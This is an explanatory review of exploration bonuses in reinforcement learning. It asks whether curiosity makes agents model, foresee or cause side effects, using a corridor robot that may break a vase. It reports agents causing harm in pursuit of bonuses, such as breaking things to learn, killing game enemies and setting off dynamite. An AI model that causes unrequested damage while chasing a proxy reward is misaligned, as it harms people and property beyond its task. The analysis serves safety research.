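# Curiosity and exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning, and whether they make agents model side effects

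## Why a reward-trained agent can ignore its side effects, and how a bonus might change that

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its designers define a reward for the job they want done, and training strengthens whatever behaviour brings in more of it. Anything the reward leaves out has no direct influence on what the agent learns. If a robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels, knocking over a vase on the way doesn't lower its reward, so training doesn't discourage it.

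An exploration bonus, also called intrinsic reward, is an extra reward that the agent computes for itself when it meets something new, surprising or informative. Designers add one because an agent that only repeats what has worked so far may never find anything better. Since the bonus does not depend on the job, it can push the agent to learn about parts of its surroundings that the job's reward leaves out, including the vase. It is less clear whether this protects the vase, because the agent could learn how vases break by breaking it.

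### States, actions and a vase

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary. At each moment the environment is in some state. The agent chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on under a given policy, with later rewards shrunk at every step by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The task reward is the reward the designers give for the job. A side effect is a change the agent causes in its environment that the task reward does not register.

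Some agents learn only a policy or a table of values. Others also learn a world model, which predicts what follows from a state and an action, and use it to compare actions before taking one. Such an agent can foresee that an action will break a vase only if its model can represent a broken vase.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor of eight positions. It starts at position 1 and earns a reward of 1 on reaching position 8, which ends the run. A vase stands at position 5. The robot can take an ordinary step forward, an ordinary step back, or a careful step forward that covers the same distance. An ordinary step into position 5 breaks the vase, while a careful step leaves it intact. The robot cannot repair a broken vase. The vase is either intact or broken, so there are 8 × 2 = 16 states.

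The reward depends only on position. With γ = 0.9, a robot at position 4 needs four steps to deliver, so the best value it can have there is 0.9³ = 0.729. This value is the same whether the vase is intact or broken, and whether the next step is ordinary or careful. A model with eight states, one for each position, therefore gives every value exactly, as long as the robot's movements do not depend on the vase, but it cannot represent the vase breaking. The vase is part of the reward-irrelevant dynamics, the regularities in how the environment changes that do not affect the task reward the agent can obtain.

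### Models that only have to get the values right

Leaving out the vase looks like a defect to anyone who cares about vases. To a designer with a limited network it looks like thrift, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned that thrift into a principle. Their condition uses the Bellman operator, the calculation that updates a guess about values by looking one step ahead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state,

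(T_π v)(s) = the average of r(s, a) + γ v(s′),

where the average runs over the actions a that π may choose in state s and the next states s′ that may follow. Write T_π for this calculation with the real environment and U_π for the same calculation with the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T_π v = U_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

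The eight-state model passes this test when the policies and functions in the two sets depend on position alone, because the calculation then doesn't involve the vase. Adding one function to V that equals 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise is enough to expose the missing breakage. For an ordinary step from position 4 with the vase intact, the real environment gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while a model in which vases never break gives 0. Grimm and colleagues proved that, in general, the class of acceptable models shrinks as policies and functions are added to the two sets, until only a perfect model of the environment remains.

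Planning rarely needs that much. A year later, in *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) dropped the free choice of functions and required only that the model give the true value of each policy in the set. They proved that if the state splits into two parts, x and y, and the values of all those policies depend only on x, the model can give y any dynamics. In the corridor, x is the position and y is the vase, so the model meets the requirement even if its vase never breaks, or breaks and mends at every step. The paper also shows a small grid world where a model allows many diagonal moves that the real environment forbids but still gives correct values.

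The model can leave out the breakage because it only has to give the right values for a restricted set of policies. If that set included a policy of turning back at the sight of a broken vase, the model would have to represent the breakage, because a robot following that policy would collect less reward after one. A robot with a parcel to deliver has no reason to follow that policy.

MuZero, a program from the company DeepMind, is the best-known system of this type. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three connected networks. One turns recent observations into a hidden state, another takes a hidden state and a candidate action and produces the next hidden state and a reward, and the last reads a policy and a value off each hidden state. Training takes a stretch of recorded experience, runs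 the model forward through the same actions for five steps, and adds up the errors:

loss = Σ over steps of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights.

The policy target comes from MuZero's own search through possible futures, and the value target combines observed rewards with that search's estimate. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the true state or with the next camera image. Grimm and colleagues later showed, under a mild smoothness assumption, that reducing this loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence for a single policy, the one the agent is following. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes MuZero's transition model as having no explicit target of its own.

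According to Murphy's comparison of training targets, other world models, such as the Dreamer family, learn by predicting observations, so a vase in view of the camera affects their loss directly. But Murphy points out that a model with limited capacity may still favour the background over small moving objects, because the background fills more of the image and so accounts for more of the error.

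### Adding the bonus

An agent with an exploration bonus learns from a combined reward, which Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write as

r = rᵉ + η rⁱ,

where rᵉ is the task reward, rⁱ the bonus and η a weight that designers often reduce as training goes on. The bonus can take many forms. It may be the error of the agent's own prediction of the next state, or a quantity that falls with the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state.

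A count-based bonus can quickly change the robot's incentives. If the robot counts visits to positions, the vase has no effect on its bonus. If it counts visits to all sixteen states, breaking the vase makes the seven positions before the delivery point count as new states. Each has three actions, so the robot has 21 untried combinations of state and action. For a while, the combined reward favours breaking the vase.

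Caron and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty that a bonus may respond to. More data would remove reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, while irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data the agent gathers. Suppose the robot gives even odds to the hypothesis that an ordinary step breaks the vase. It then has one bit of reducible uncertainty, which a single ordinary step into position 5 removes. Suppose also that a lamp in the corridor flickers at random, with even odds of being on or off, and that the robot has already learned those odds. The lamp stays unpredictable, and the robot learns nothing more by watching it.

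Information gain is the quantity that tells these cases apart. It is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works:

information gain = H(θ | data so far) − H(θ | data so far and the next observation),

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is one bit for the first ordinary step into position 5, zero for the next, and zero for the lamp throughout. Caron and colleagues proved that bonuses of this kind fade to zero once the agent is certain enough about its environment. A bonus for raw prediction error has no such guarantee and can go on rewarding the robot for the lamp. The vase fares no better under the more careful bonus, though. The robot earns its one bit by an act that may break the vase.

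### Through the data or through the representation

A bonus could lead the agent to model the vase again by changing the data it collects. If a robot has settled on only careful steps or only ordinary ones, it has seen the vase only survive or only break. A bonus makes it try both kinds of step, so its data includes both outcomes.

There is good evidence that such gaps in the data matter. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control problems and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the returns that the learned models predicted with the real ones. The errors grew as the policy being evaluated became less like the one that had collected the data. MuZero's search partly hides this weakness because it leans towards actions the agent already favours, where the model is more accurate. This doesn't help when the agent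 is about to do something unusual, which is when an unfamiliar side effect is most likely.

The robot's model may leave out the vase even with more data. Suppose the robot's memory holds a million passes through position 5, half of which broke the vase, and its model is trained with MuZero's loss. The remaining reward, the value and the best policy are the same whether or not the vase broke. A network that maps "position 5, vase intact" and "position 5, vase broken" to one hidden state therefore gets as low a loss as a network that keeps them apart, and another million passes would not change that.

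Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured something close to this. She hid four slowly changing quantities in a stream of images, next to a distractor that dominated the picture, and trained a world model in the style of DreamerV3. A linear readout could recover the four quantities from the images with an R² of about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. When the readout used the model's internal state instead, R² was 0.10 if the model had been trained to predict one value and 0.765 if it had been trained to predict all four quantities. As Vakalis raised the number of independent targets from one to four, the number of quantities she could recover rose in step. A single reward was enough where image reconstruction alone already captured a quantity. The results show that information can be plainly present in the data but mostly absent from the model. However,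 the test used artificial images and linear targets, and it concerned quantities that mattered to the task, so it does not settle whether an agent would model a vase that is irrelevant to its task.

The other route is to change what the network learns to represent, which a bonus can do in two ways. First, if the bonus depends on predicting the next observation, the agent needs a network to predict it, and that network may have to predict the broken pieces. Whether it does depends largely on which features of the observation it predicts, a difficulty for prediction-error curiosity in particular. Second, Caron and colleagues note that adding a bonus alters the reward function and therefore every value computed from it. If a robot counts visits to all sixteen states, its combined values for an intact and a broken vase differ, and an eight-state model now gets them wrong. But as the counts grow,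 the bonus fades and the two values converge again, so the loss no longer penalises a network for merging the two states.

Designers can change the agent's representation without a bonus, for example by training on more rewards, so it is hard to tell how much a bonus contributes. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) argues that training on sufficiently diverse rewards implicitly encodes the environment's dynamics, which fits the shrinking class of models in the 2020 result. An agent trained on a single reward appears to gain narrower knowledge. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports that an agent with no explicit world model, trained on the survival game Crafter, formed an implicit one. Its value function had captured the requirements for achievements, the causes of gains and losses in health, and the fact that the reward was finite, all of which are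 relevant to its score.

Another option is to sort information by whether the agent can affect it. Denoised MDP, a method from 2022, counts information as useful only if it is both controllable and related to reward, according to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024). The vase is controllable but unrelated to reward, so this filter would remove it. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts by the same two properties but keeps all four resulting groups, one of which could include side effects. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) models what actions change, which can be defined without reward. If a curious agent models its side effects, the cause may be its bonus, or it may be an observation-predicting loss that would have had the same effect without the bonus. Finding out which requires comparing the same network with and without the bonus.

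### Foreseeing, reaching and avoiding

An agent can model a vase and still break it. The agent foresees harm when its model predicts the harm before the agent takes the action that causes it. It reaches harm when its learned behaviour causes the harm or comes close to causing it. It avoids harm when it could have caused the harm but acts otherwise.

Each of these outcomes can occur without the others. The robot with eight states reaches the harm without foreseeing it, while a robot that studied recordings of other robots' accidents could foresee the harm without ever having reached it. A robot with a perfect sixteen-state model may foresee the breakage and cause it anyway, because both steps from position 4 are still worth 0.729. To prefer the careful step, it needs something beyond the model, such as a penalty of 0.1 for breaking the vase, which would cut the value of the ordinary step to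 0.629 and leave the careful step at 0.729. An exploration bonus contains no such penalty and can even favor breaking the vase, as the 21 untried combinations showed. A robot that spares the vase may also have settled on careful steps by chance, so sparing it is not evidence of foresight.

For any exploration bonus, we should ask what it makes the agent learn about side effects, and whether it makes harm easier to foresee or only makes the agent more likely to cause it.

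## The Intrinsic Curiosity Module and what its features leave out

The simplest curiosity bonus grows with an agent's error in predicting its next observation, so the agent heads for places it does not yet understand. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this bonus in 1991. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) distinguish it from another proposal he published in 1991, which rewards the agent for getting better at predicting.

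Prediction error works poorly as a reward when the agent has to predict raw camera images. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which could hold an agent's attention just as the flickering lamp in the corridor could. Rewarding improvement in prediction would avoid this, but they knew of no practical way to measure that improvement. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent has to predict.

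### How the module works

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module has three networks. An encoder φ turns the state s_t (the current camera frame and the three before it, in greyscale) into 288 numbers called features. An inverse model takes the features before and after a step, φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), and predicts the action a_t that came between them. A forward model takes φ(s_t) and a_t and predicts the next features. If φ̂(s_{t+1}) is that prediction, the bonus is

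rⁱ_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²,

where η sets the scale. The policy learns to maximise the task reward plus this bonus, while the module minimises

(1 − β) × inverse loss + β × forward loss,

with β = 0.2. According to Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, only the inverse loss trains the encoder. This matters because an encoder trained only to make the forward model's job easy could give every image the same features, which would make prediction perfect and the bonus zero. What the features contain therefore depends on what helps to identify the action.

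Pathak and colleagues divide everything that can change the agent's observations into three classes:

- things the agent can control;
- things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver;
- things that it cannot control and that do not affect it, such as the leaves.

They argue that good features should cover the first two classes and ignore the leaves. A side effect is a change the agent causes, so it belongs with the things the agent can control. This division looks promising for the vase in the corridor because it doesn't depend on the task reward. A value-equivalent model may leave the vase out because the vase makes no difference to that reward.

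### What the inverse loss asks of the vase

However, the training loss does not enforce the division. Suppose first that the corridor robot can only step forward or back. Its change of position then identifies the step it took, so an encoder that records only position lets the inverse model predict the action correctly every time. Encoding the vase as well cannot improve those predictions. The forward model soon predicts position perfectly too, so the bonus is zero even when the vase shatters.

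The careful step complicates this, because it covers the same distance as an ordinary step forward. If the robot chooses between the two equally often, a move from position 4 to position 5 leaves one bit of uncertainty about the action. An intact vase that is still intact afterwards shows that the step was careful, and a newly broken one shows that it was ordinary. Here the inverse model does benefit from seeing the vase. In general, the most that its loss can fall when the features include the vase is

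H(a | x, x′) − H(a | x, x′, v, v′),

where H is entropy, v is the state of the vase, x is everything else in the features, and the primes mark values after the step. If the camera also shows how the robot moved, for instance because it lowers its arm during a careful step, then x and x′ already identify the action. The difference is zero and the encoder can drop the vase at no cost.

The network may still encode the vase by accident, because the module has no term that penalises surplus features. Suppose one feature is 0 for an intact vase and 1 for a broken one, and set η = 1. A forward model that has never been trained on a breakage predicts 0, so the first breakage earns a bonus of ½ × (0 − 1)² = 0.5. As with information gain, the robot learns to predict the harm by causing it. Once the model has learned that an ordinary step breaks the vase, it predicts 1 and the bonus disappears.

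That prediction may not stop the agent from breaking the next vase either. Ivashkov and colleagues point out that the policy in this design has its own encoder and that the module's encoder is used only to compute the bonus. The forward model can predict the breakage, but the policy does not use it to choose actions.

The inverse model's features are even less likely to capture delayed effects. Suppose an ordinary step makes the vase wobble imperceptibly, and it falls two steps later. The inverse model predicts an action from the states just before and after it, so when the vase falls, the model is predicting an action that didn't cause the fall. Seeing the vase fall doesn't help with that prediction unless the robot's later choices depend on its earlier ones. The same is true of distant effects, such as a leak that starts when the robot bumps something but comes into view much later. The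 robot caused both changes, but the inverse loss doesn't train the encoder to represent them any more than it trains it to represent the leaves.

The loss also does not clearly train the features to represent the other driver's vehicle. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include it, but also write that the features have no incentive to include anything the agent's actions do not influence.

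### VizDoom and Mario

The module was built for exploration and did well at it. Pathak and colleagues first tested it in VizDoom, a 3D game environment, on a map of nine rooms where the agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. They compared A3C, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the module, and also tested a version of the module that predicted pixels instead of features.

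When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, plain A3C failed, but both curious agents, the pixel version and the one with the full module, learned the task. Agents given random noise in place of the curiosity bonus never reached the vest from that distance, so adding just any extra reward was not enough. At 350 steps, plain A3C and the pixel version never succeeded, while the agent with the full module achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs.

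In another test, white noise that the agent could not influence filled 40% of the image. At 270 steps, the full module still solved the task, but the pixel version did much worse than it had without the noise. This is good evidence that the inverse loss can filter out distractions. The test provides little evidence about side effects, because the agent could only move forward, left or right or do nothing, so it could do little damage.

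In Super Mario Bros., the agent received no reward from the game but still crossed more than 30% of the first level, where it was stopped by a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. Without further training, the same policy covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, compared with 12 for an agent trained there from scratch for the same number of iterations. Further training on that level with the bonus alone reduced the distance to 97. The agent could not get past a difficult point, had little left to be curious about and gradually lost its skill.

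On the first level the agent also learned to kill enemies, although it received no reward for killing them. Pathak and colleagues suggest that this let it reach new parts of the game. If so, a curiosity bonus can make harm more likely because the harm lets the agent reach something new, even if the bonus doesn't reward the harm itself and the module's features don't represent it.

### Four kinds of features in 54 environments

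Pathak and his co-authors chose inverse-dynamics features, which are trained by predicting the action, but a forward model can use other features. Burda and colleagues, who included Pathak, compared four kinds: raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features, the output of a network with random, frozen weights, and the features of a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. They used 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. In the main experiments, the agents received neither a task reward nor a signal that an episode had ended.

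"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" uses three standards to judge features. Stable features do not change during training, compact features have few dimensions and leave out irrelevant detail, and sufficient features contain all the important information. According to the paper, if features are insufficient, the agent may get no bonus for exploring something that matters.

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
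|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |

Inverse dynamics gets a "maybe" because its features may miss important things that the agent "cannot immediately affect". The word "immediately" matters for side effects because it means the features may miss delayed effects, such as a vase that falls two steps after the agent's action, as well as things like another driver's vehicle.

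Pixels, which include the vase, performed badly in every environment. Burda and colleagues think small, irrelevant details may dominate the prediction error. The autoencoder did reasonably well but was somewhat unstable. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in 55% of the games and seemed to transfer better to new Mario levels.

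These scores don't show which features would retain information about a vase. A game's score only roughly measures how much an agent explores, and Burda and colleagues did not test which objects the features encoded. Random features did nearly as well as features trained to identify actions, so a good score is weak evidence that the features represent what the agent controls.

One of their examples, the game Breakout, is relevant to harm. The player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and each brick disappears when struck. They suggest that the agent keeps breaking bricks because the remaining pattern grows more complex, which keeps it curious. Breakout awards points for breaking bricks, but in a room full of vases the same bonus could encourage an agent to break things that nobody wanted broken.

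### When identifying the action is not enough

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, gave "sufficient" a precise meaning. Features are sufficient for a reward function if any two states with the same features also have the same optimal value for every action. They then studied the inverse objective in an idealised form,

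H(a | z) − H(a | z, z′),

where a is the action, z the current features and z′ the features one or more steps later. It measures how much a later state reveals about the action, given the current one.

They proved that features can maximise this objective without being sufficient. Their counterexample has two states in which the same action leads to different places. Features that merge the two states still allow the inverse model to identify every action, because the destination reveals which action was taken. But the best plan requires a different action in each state, and an agent that could not tell them apart earned half the optimal return. Requiring the features to predict the immediate reward as well does not help if both states give the same immediate reward.

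In a simple game where a paddle catches falling fruit, inverse-dynamics features recorded the fruit poorly because the paddle does not control it. The features were trained on 50,000 random steps and frozen before an agent was trained on top of them. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score.

Rakelly and colleagues also proved that a forward objective is sufficient for every reward function. It maximises

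H(z′) − H(z′ | z, a),

where z′ now stands for the features exactly one step later.

"Every reward function" includes one that penalises broken vases, so these features must distinguish a broken vase from an intact one. The module's forward loss does not guarantee this. It corresponds only to the second entropy term, which constant features would also minimise, and it does not train the encoder anyway. The drawback of the forward objective is that the features must retain all predictable information, even if no one will ever need it.

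Another remedy keeps the inverse model but extends it over several steps. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) proposes AC-State, which predicts the first action of a sequence from the observations at its start and end. Among the encoders that give the best predictions, it searches for the one with the fewest distinct states.

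This makes the vase informative even if the camera shows how the robot moves. Suppose the robot goes from position 4 to position 6 in two steps. At the end, its arm shows only how it took the last step, but the vase still shows how it took the first. A longer gap can also give the wobbling vase time to fall.

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions amid distractions such as a television and flashing lights. AC-State recovered all nine positions, while a one-step inverse model merged three of them, as their theory had predicted.

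Their proof assumes that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other within a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that this excludes unsafe environments and irreversible changes. A robot that cannot repair a vase cannot get from "broken" back to "intact", so the guarantee does not apply to it. In practice, a robot that learns from one continuous run also sees its vase break only once, which gives it very little data about the event we most want it to foresee.

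Even where changes are reversible, looking ahead may not be enough. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found that AC-State wrongly merges some controllable states. If the shortest route between any two states takes at most D steps, the method may have to look as many as 2D² + D steps ahead, and if the environment moves in a regular cycle, it may fail however far ahead it looks. They fixed this by adding a loss for predicting the next state's features from the current features and the action. Both this fix and the result of Rakelly and colleagues suggest that an agent should learn what its actions lead to, as well as which action it took.

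### Where inverse models stand in 2026

In 2026, researchers mostly use inverse models to train representations, with or without a curiosity bonus. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that many effective world models omit inverse models, while others use them as light regularisation. *EnvRL* (2026) trains agents to identify past actions as a complement to predicting future states.

Ivashkov and colleagues give the one-step inverse loss a larger role. They train a world model on recorded experience, without an exploration bonus. Both the forward loss and the inverse loss train the encoder, and the inverse loss stops it from giving every image the same features. In one test, a triangle moved and rotated while the agent controlled only its position. The features encoded the triangle's position but not its angle, so images reconstructed from them showed a blur in the right place.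 Ivashkov and colleagues accept that such a model may discard information that later tasks need, and call this "a feature rather than a bug".

The results on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block, come closest to a measurement of side effects. A linear readout of the inverse model's features recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.993, but the block's orientation with only 0.664. A comparison model without the inverse loss reached 0.931 for the orientation. A small nonlinear network raised the inverse model's figure to 0.882, so its features still contained most of the information about the block's orientation, though they represented the block less well than the agent.

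Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, split the features into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part, and plan with only the controllable part. An inverse loss trains the controllable part, while an opposing loss removes information about the action from the uncontrollable part. With two moving rectangles at the edge of the image, their agent moved a simulated arm to a target in 48% of trials, compared with 10% for the model of Ivashkov and colleagues. Without distractions, their agent succeeded in 61% of trials, compared with 66% for that model.

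This design could still leave the vase out of both parts. If the vase breaking reveals the robot's action, the opposing loss pushes the vase out of the uncontrollable part, and if the robot's movement reveals the action just as well, the inverse loss does not require the vase to be in the controllable part. The design also assumes that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part. Byrd and colleagues say a person working next to the robot would require an extended model.

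The agent's behaviour matters as well as its loss, because guarantees for inverse models assume broad data collected by a policy whose actions don't depend on anything the agent cannot control (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026, *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*). A curious agent may not meet that condition. If its features represent some of the leaves, it may follow them, and its actions then depend on them.

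The most encouraging result for delayed effects comes from Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. They study systems in which a small disturbance grows unless the controller corrects it, much as a slight knock can topple a vase. They first show that forward prediction can also lose information that matters. A model trained to predict its own next features can reach the lowest possible loss while discarding every such disturbance, even with a standard safeguard against constant features.

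Their remedy is to reconstruct the whole sequence of actions from the features at its start and end. For linear systems, they prove that if the actions vary enough and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder must keep every direction of change that the agent can cause within the length of the sequence. The method also helped in nonlinear simulations, including balancing a pole and walking, but the proof does not cover these or other nonlinear changes, such as a vase shattering.

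## The noisy TV and the attempts to cure it

A bonus for prediction error shrinks only if the error shrinks. Suppose the corridor robot predicts a number between 0 and 1 for each event, where 1 means that the event happens, and earns the squared error as its bonus. Every run starts with a new vase, and an ordinary step into position 5 always breaks it. Once the robot has learned this, it predicts 1 and the bonus is 0. The flickering lamp behaves like a fair coin, so the best prediction is 0.5. The outcome is always 0 or 1, so the bonus is 0.5² = 0.25 every time, however long the robot watches.

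In general, if an event has probability q and the model predicts p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Learning can reduce only the second term, which can fall to zero. Suppose the robot's prediction for the vase starts at 0 and closes half the remaining gap after each breakage. The squared errors are 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 1.33, however many vases the robot breaks. A thousand looks at the lamp give a total bonus of 250. In the long run, then, the bonus draws the robot to noise and away from the consequences of its actions.

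Other measures of error have the same problem. Burda and colleagues point out that if the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome, even a perfect model's expected bonus equals the entropy of the event, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random. The noisy TV problem is named after the standard example, a television showing static or random channels. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that even an ideal agent that knows the odds keeps a random display running under rewards of this kind.

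### A television, a doorway and some dynamite

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a 3D maze with nine rooms, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from its start. The agent never got there with the task reward alone, but with a curiosity bonus it usually learned to get there every time. They then added a TV and an action that changed its channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

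The TV slowed agents with inverse-dynamics features as well as agents with random ones, even though inverse-dynamics features had filtered out white noise in VizDoom. This is probably because the agent controlled the TV's noise but not the white noise. The inverse model has to infer the agent's action, and a new channel is evidence that the agent pressed the button. Features that distinguish channels therefore help the model, whereas features that track leaves moving in the wind do not. This matters for side effects because the agent causes those too.

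The second case was an accident. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. They used "sticky actions", a common setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not know whether one more step would take it across. It finished with an average score of 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for an agent with the paper's proposed bonus, which rewards errors in predicting a fixed random function of what the agent sees.

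Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best model available. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Because of the third, a deterministic event can also act as a noisy TV. Physics determines where the pieces of a broken vase land, but a small model will not predict the position of every shard. If the model's features include the shards, breaking vases could keep producing a bonus long after the robot has learned that vases break.

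Something similar happened in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player robs banks in a maze and evades the police. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) noticed that an agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and no task reward kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. Nobody had added a TV to this game, but the agent could not predict when the dynamite would explode or where the banks would reappear, so its bonus gave it no reason to stop setting off explosions.

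Some curious agents avoid the trap, and how much harm the noise does depends on the environment and on the features in which the agent measures its error. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 exploration objectives in agents that learn world models. Plain prediction error did very well in Craftax, a version of the survival game Crafter, while many of the more elaborate bonuses did no better there than random exploration.

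### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber's other proposal from 1991 was to reward learning progress, the improvement in the agent's predictions. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives a common version:

bonus = log p(outcome | model after learning from it) − log p(outcome | model before).

Suppose the robot first estimates a 0.5 chance that the vase will break, then 0.9 after one breakage and 0.98 after two. The bonus is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits for the first breakage and 0.12 bits for the second. The total bonus cannot exceed log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, which is also the information gain for this vase. The lamp gives almost no bonus once the model has settled on even odds, because another flicker hardly changes the model.

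This gives the robot a reason to learn about a regular side effect and then removes the reason to keep causing it. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) treats that loss of motivation as a drawback, because the reward for any one behaviour is short-lived. For the vases it is mostly an advantage. But once the robot stops breaking vases, its model is trained mainly on other things and may get worse at predicting breakages.

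Progress is harder to measure than to define for one vase. According to *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), the literature contains no agreed definition, only ways of approximating one. A simple way is to take one training step on an outcome and measure how far the error on that outcome falls. But the step always moves the model towards that outcome, even if it is noise. Suppose the model moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. The fall in squared error then averages 0.05 per flicker of the lamp and never fades. A vase that the model at first expects to survive gives a total reward of 1, so 20 flickers give as much reward as everything the robot can learn about the vase. Smaller and smaller steps would solve this, but they would also slow the learning of anything new.

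### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept prediction error and subtracted the part that the agent expects to be random. Their network has two outputs, a prediction of the next state and a variance that says how far off the prediction is likely to be. The bonus is

squared error − η × predicted variance,

where η is a weight. For a single number, the network minimises

squared error / variance + λ log(variance).

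A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1, the best variance equals the average squared error. For the lamp that is 0.25, so with η = 1 the average bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. An unfamiliar breakage still produces a bonus if its squared error is larger than the predicted variance.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one action replaced about half of the next observation with random values. An agent with ordinary curiosity then explored far fewer states, while their agent was almost unaffected. Ensemble disagreement, which rewards an agent when several models make different predictions, also worked despite the noise in the grid worlds. In Mario and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the screen with random photographs, ensemble disagreement failed but their method still worked.

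In Bank Heist, the version that predicted pixels learned that the police left it alone if it robbed no banks, and used the time to explore. It explored the maze well in two of its five runs, extremely well in another two, and stopped exploring in one. The agent avoided robbing banks because being chased got in the way of exploring, so this is weak evidence that removing noise from a bonus makes an agent safer in general.

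The Mario and Space Invaders experiments use η = 2. The lamp's reward is then 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the robot does best to stay away from it. By the same formula, a vase that breaks half the time would also give a reward of −0.25 per step, and the robot would learn to avoid it. A vase that always breaks would bring no penalty, because the penalty depends only on how unpredictable the damage is.

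Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. They also warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where the robot is most likely to meet harm it has not learned to predict.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) starts with a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on six and loses. The player could not have predicted this, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. The loss follows from that and the rules, so another bet would teach the player nothing about the game.

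Their method gives the agent a similar kind of hindsight. One network looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a hidden variable z. A second network has to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and z. The bonus combines two quantities:

bonus = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence of z on the state and action.

Without the second quantity, z could copy the outcome, and the agent would find nothing surprising. The penalty on dependence pushes z to contain only what the agent could not have predicted. For the lamp, z records whether it came on. If a vase always breaks, the breakage is predictable, so z leaves it out and the second network must learn to predict it from the state and the action. The robot earns a bonus until the network has learned this. Jarrett and colleagues proved that the bonus vanishes at the best parameters, provided the networks can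 represent the environment.

"Curiosity in Hindsight" adds hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts its own learned features. In a small maze with a 5 × 5 view, one action covered the view with random pixels. BYOL-Explore kept choosing that action, while the version with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, but the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. Each comparison used three runs.

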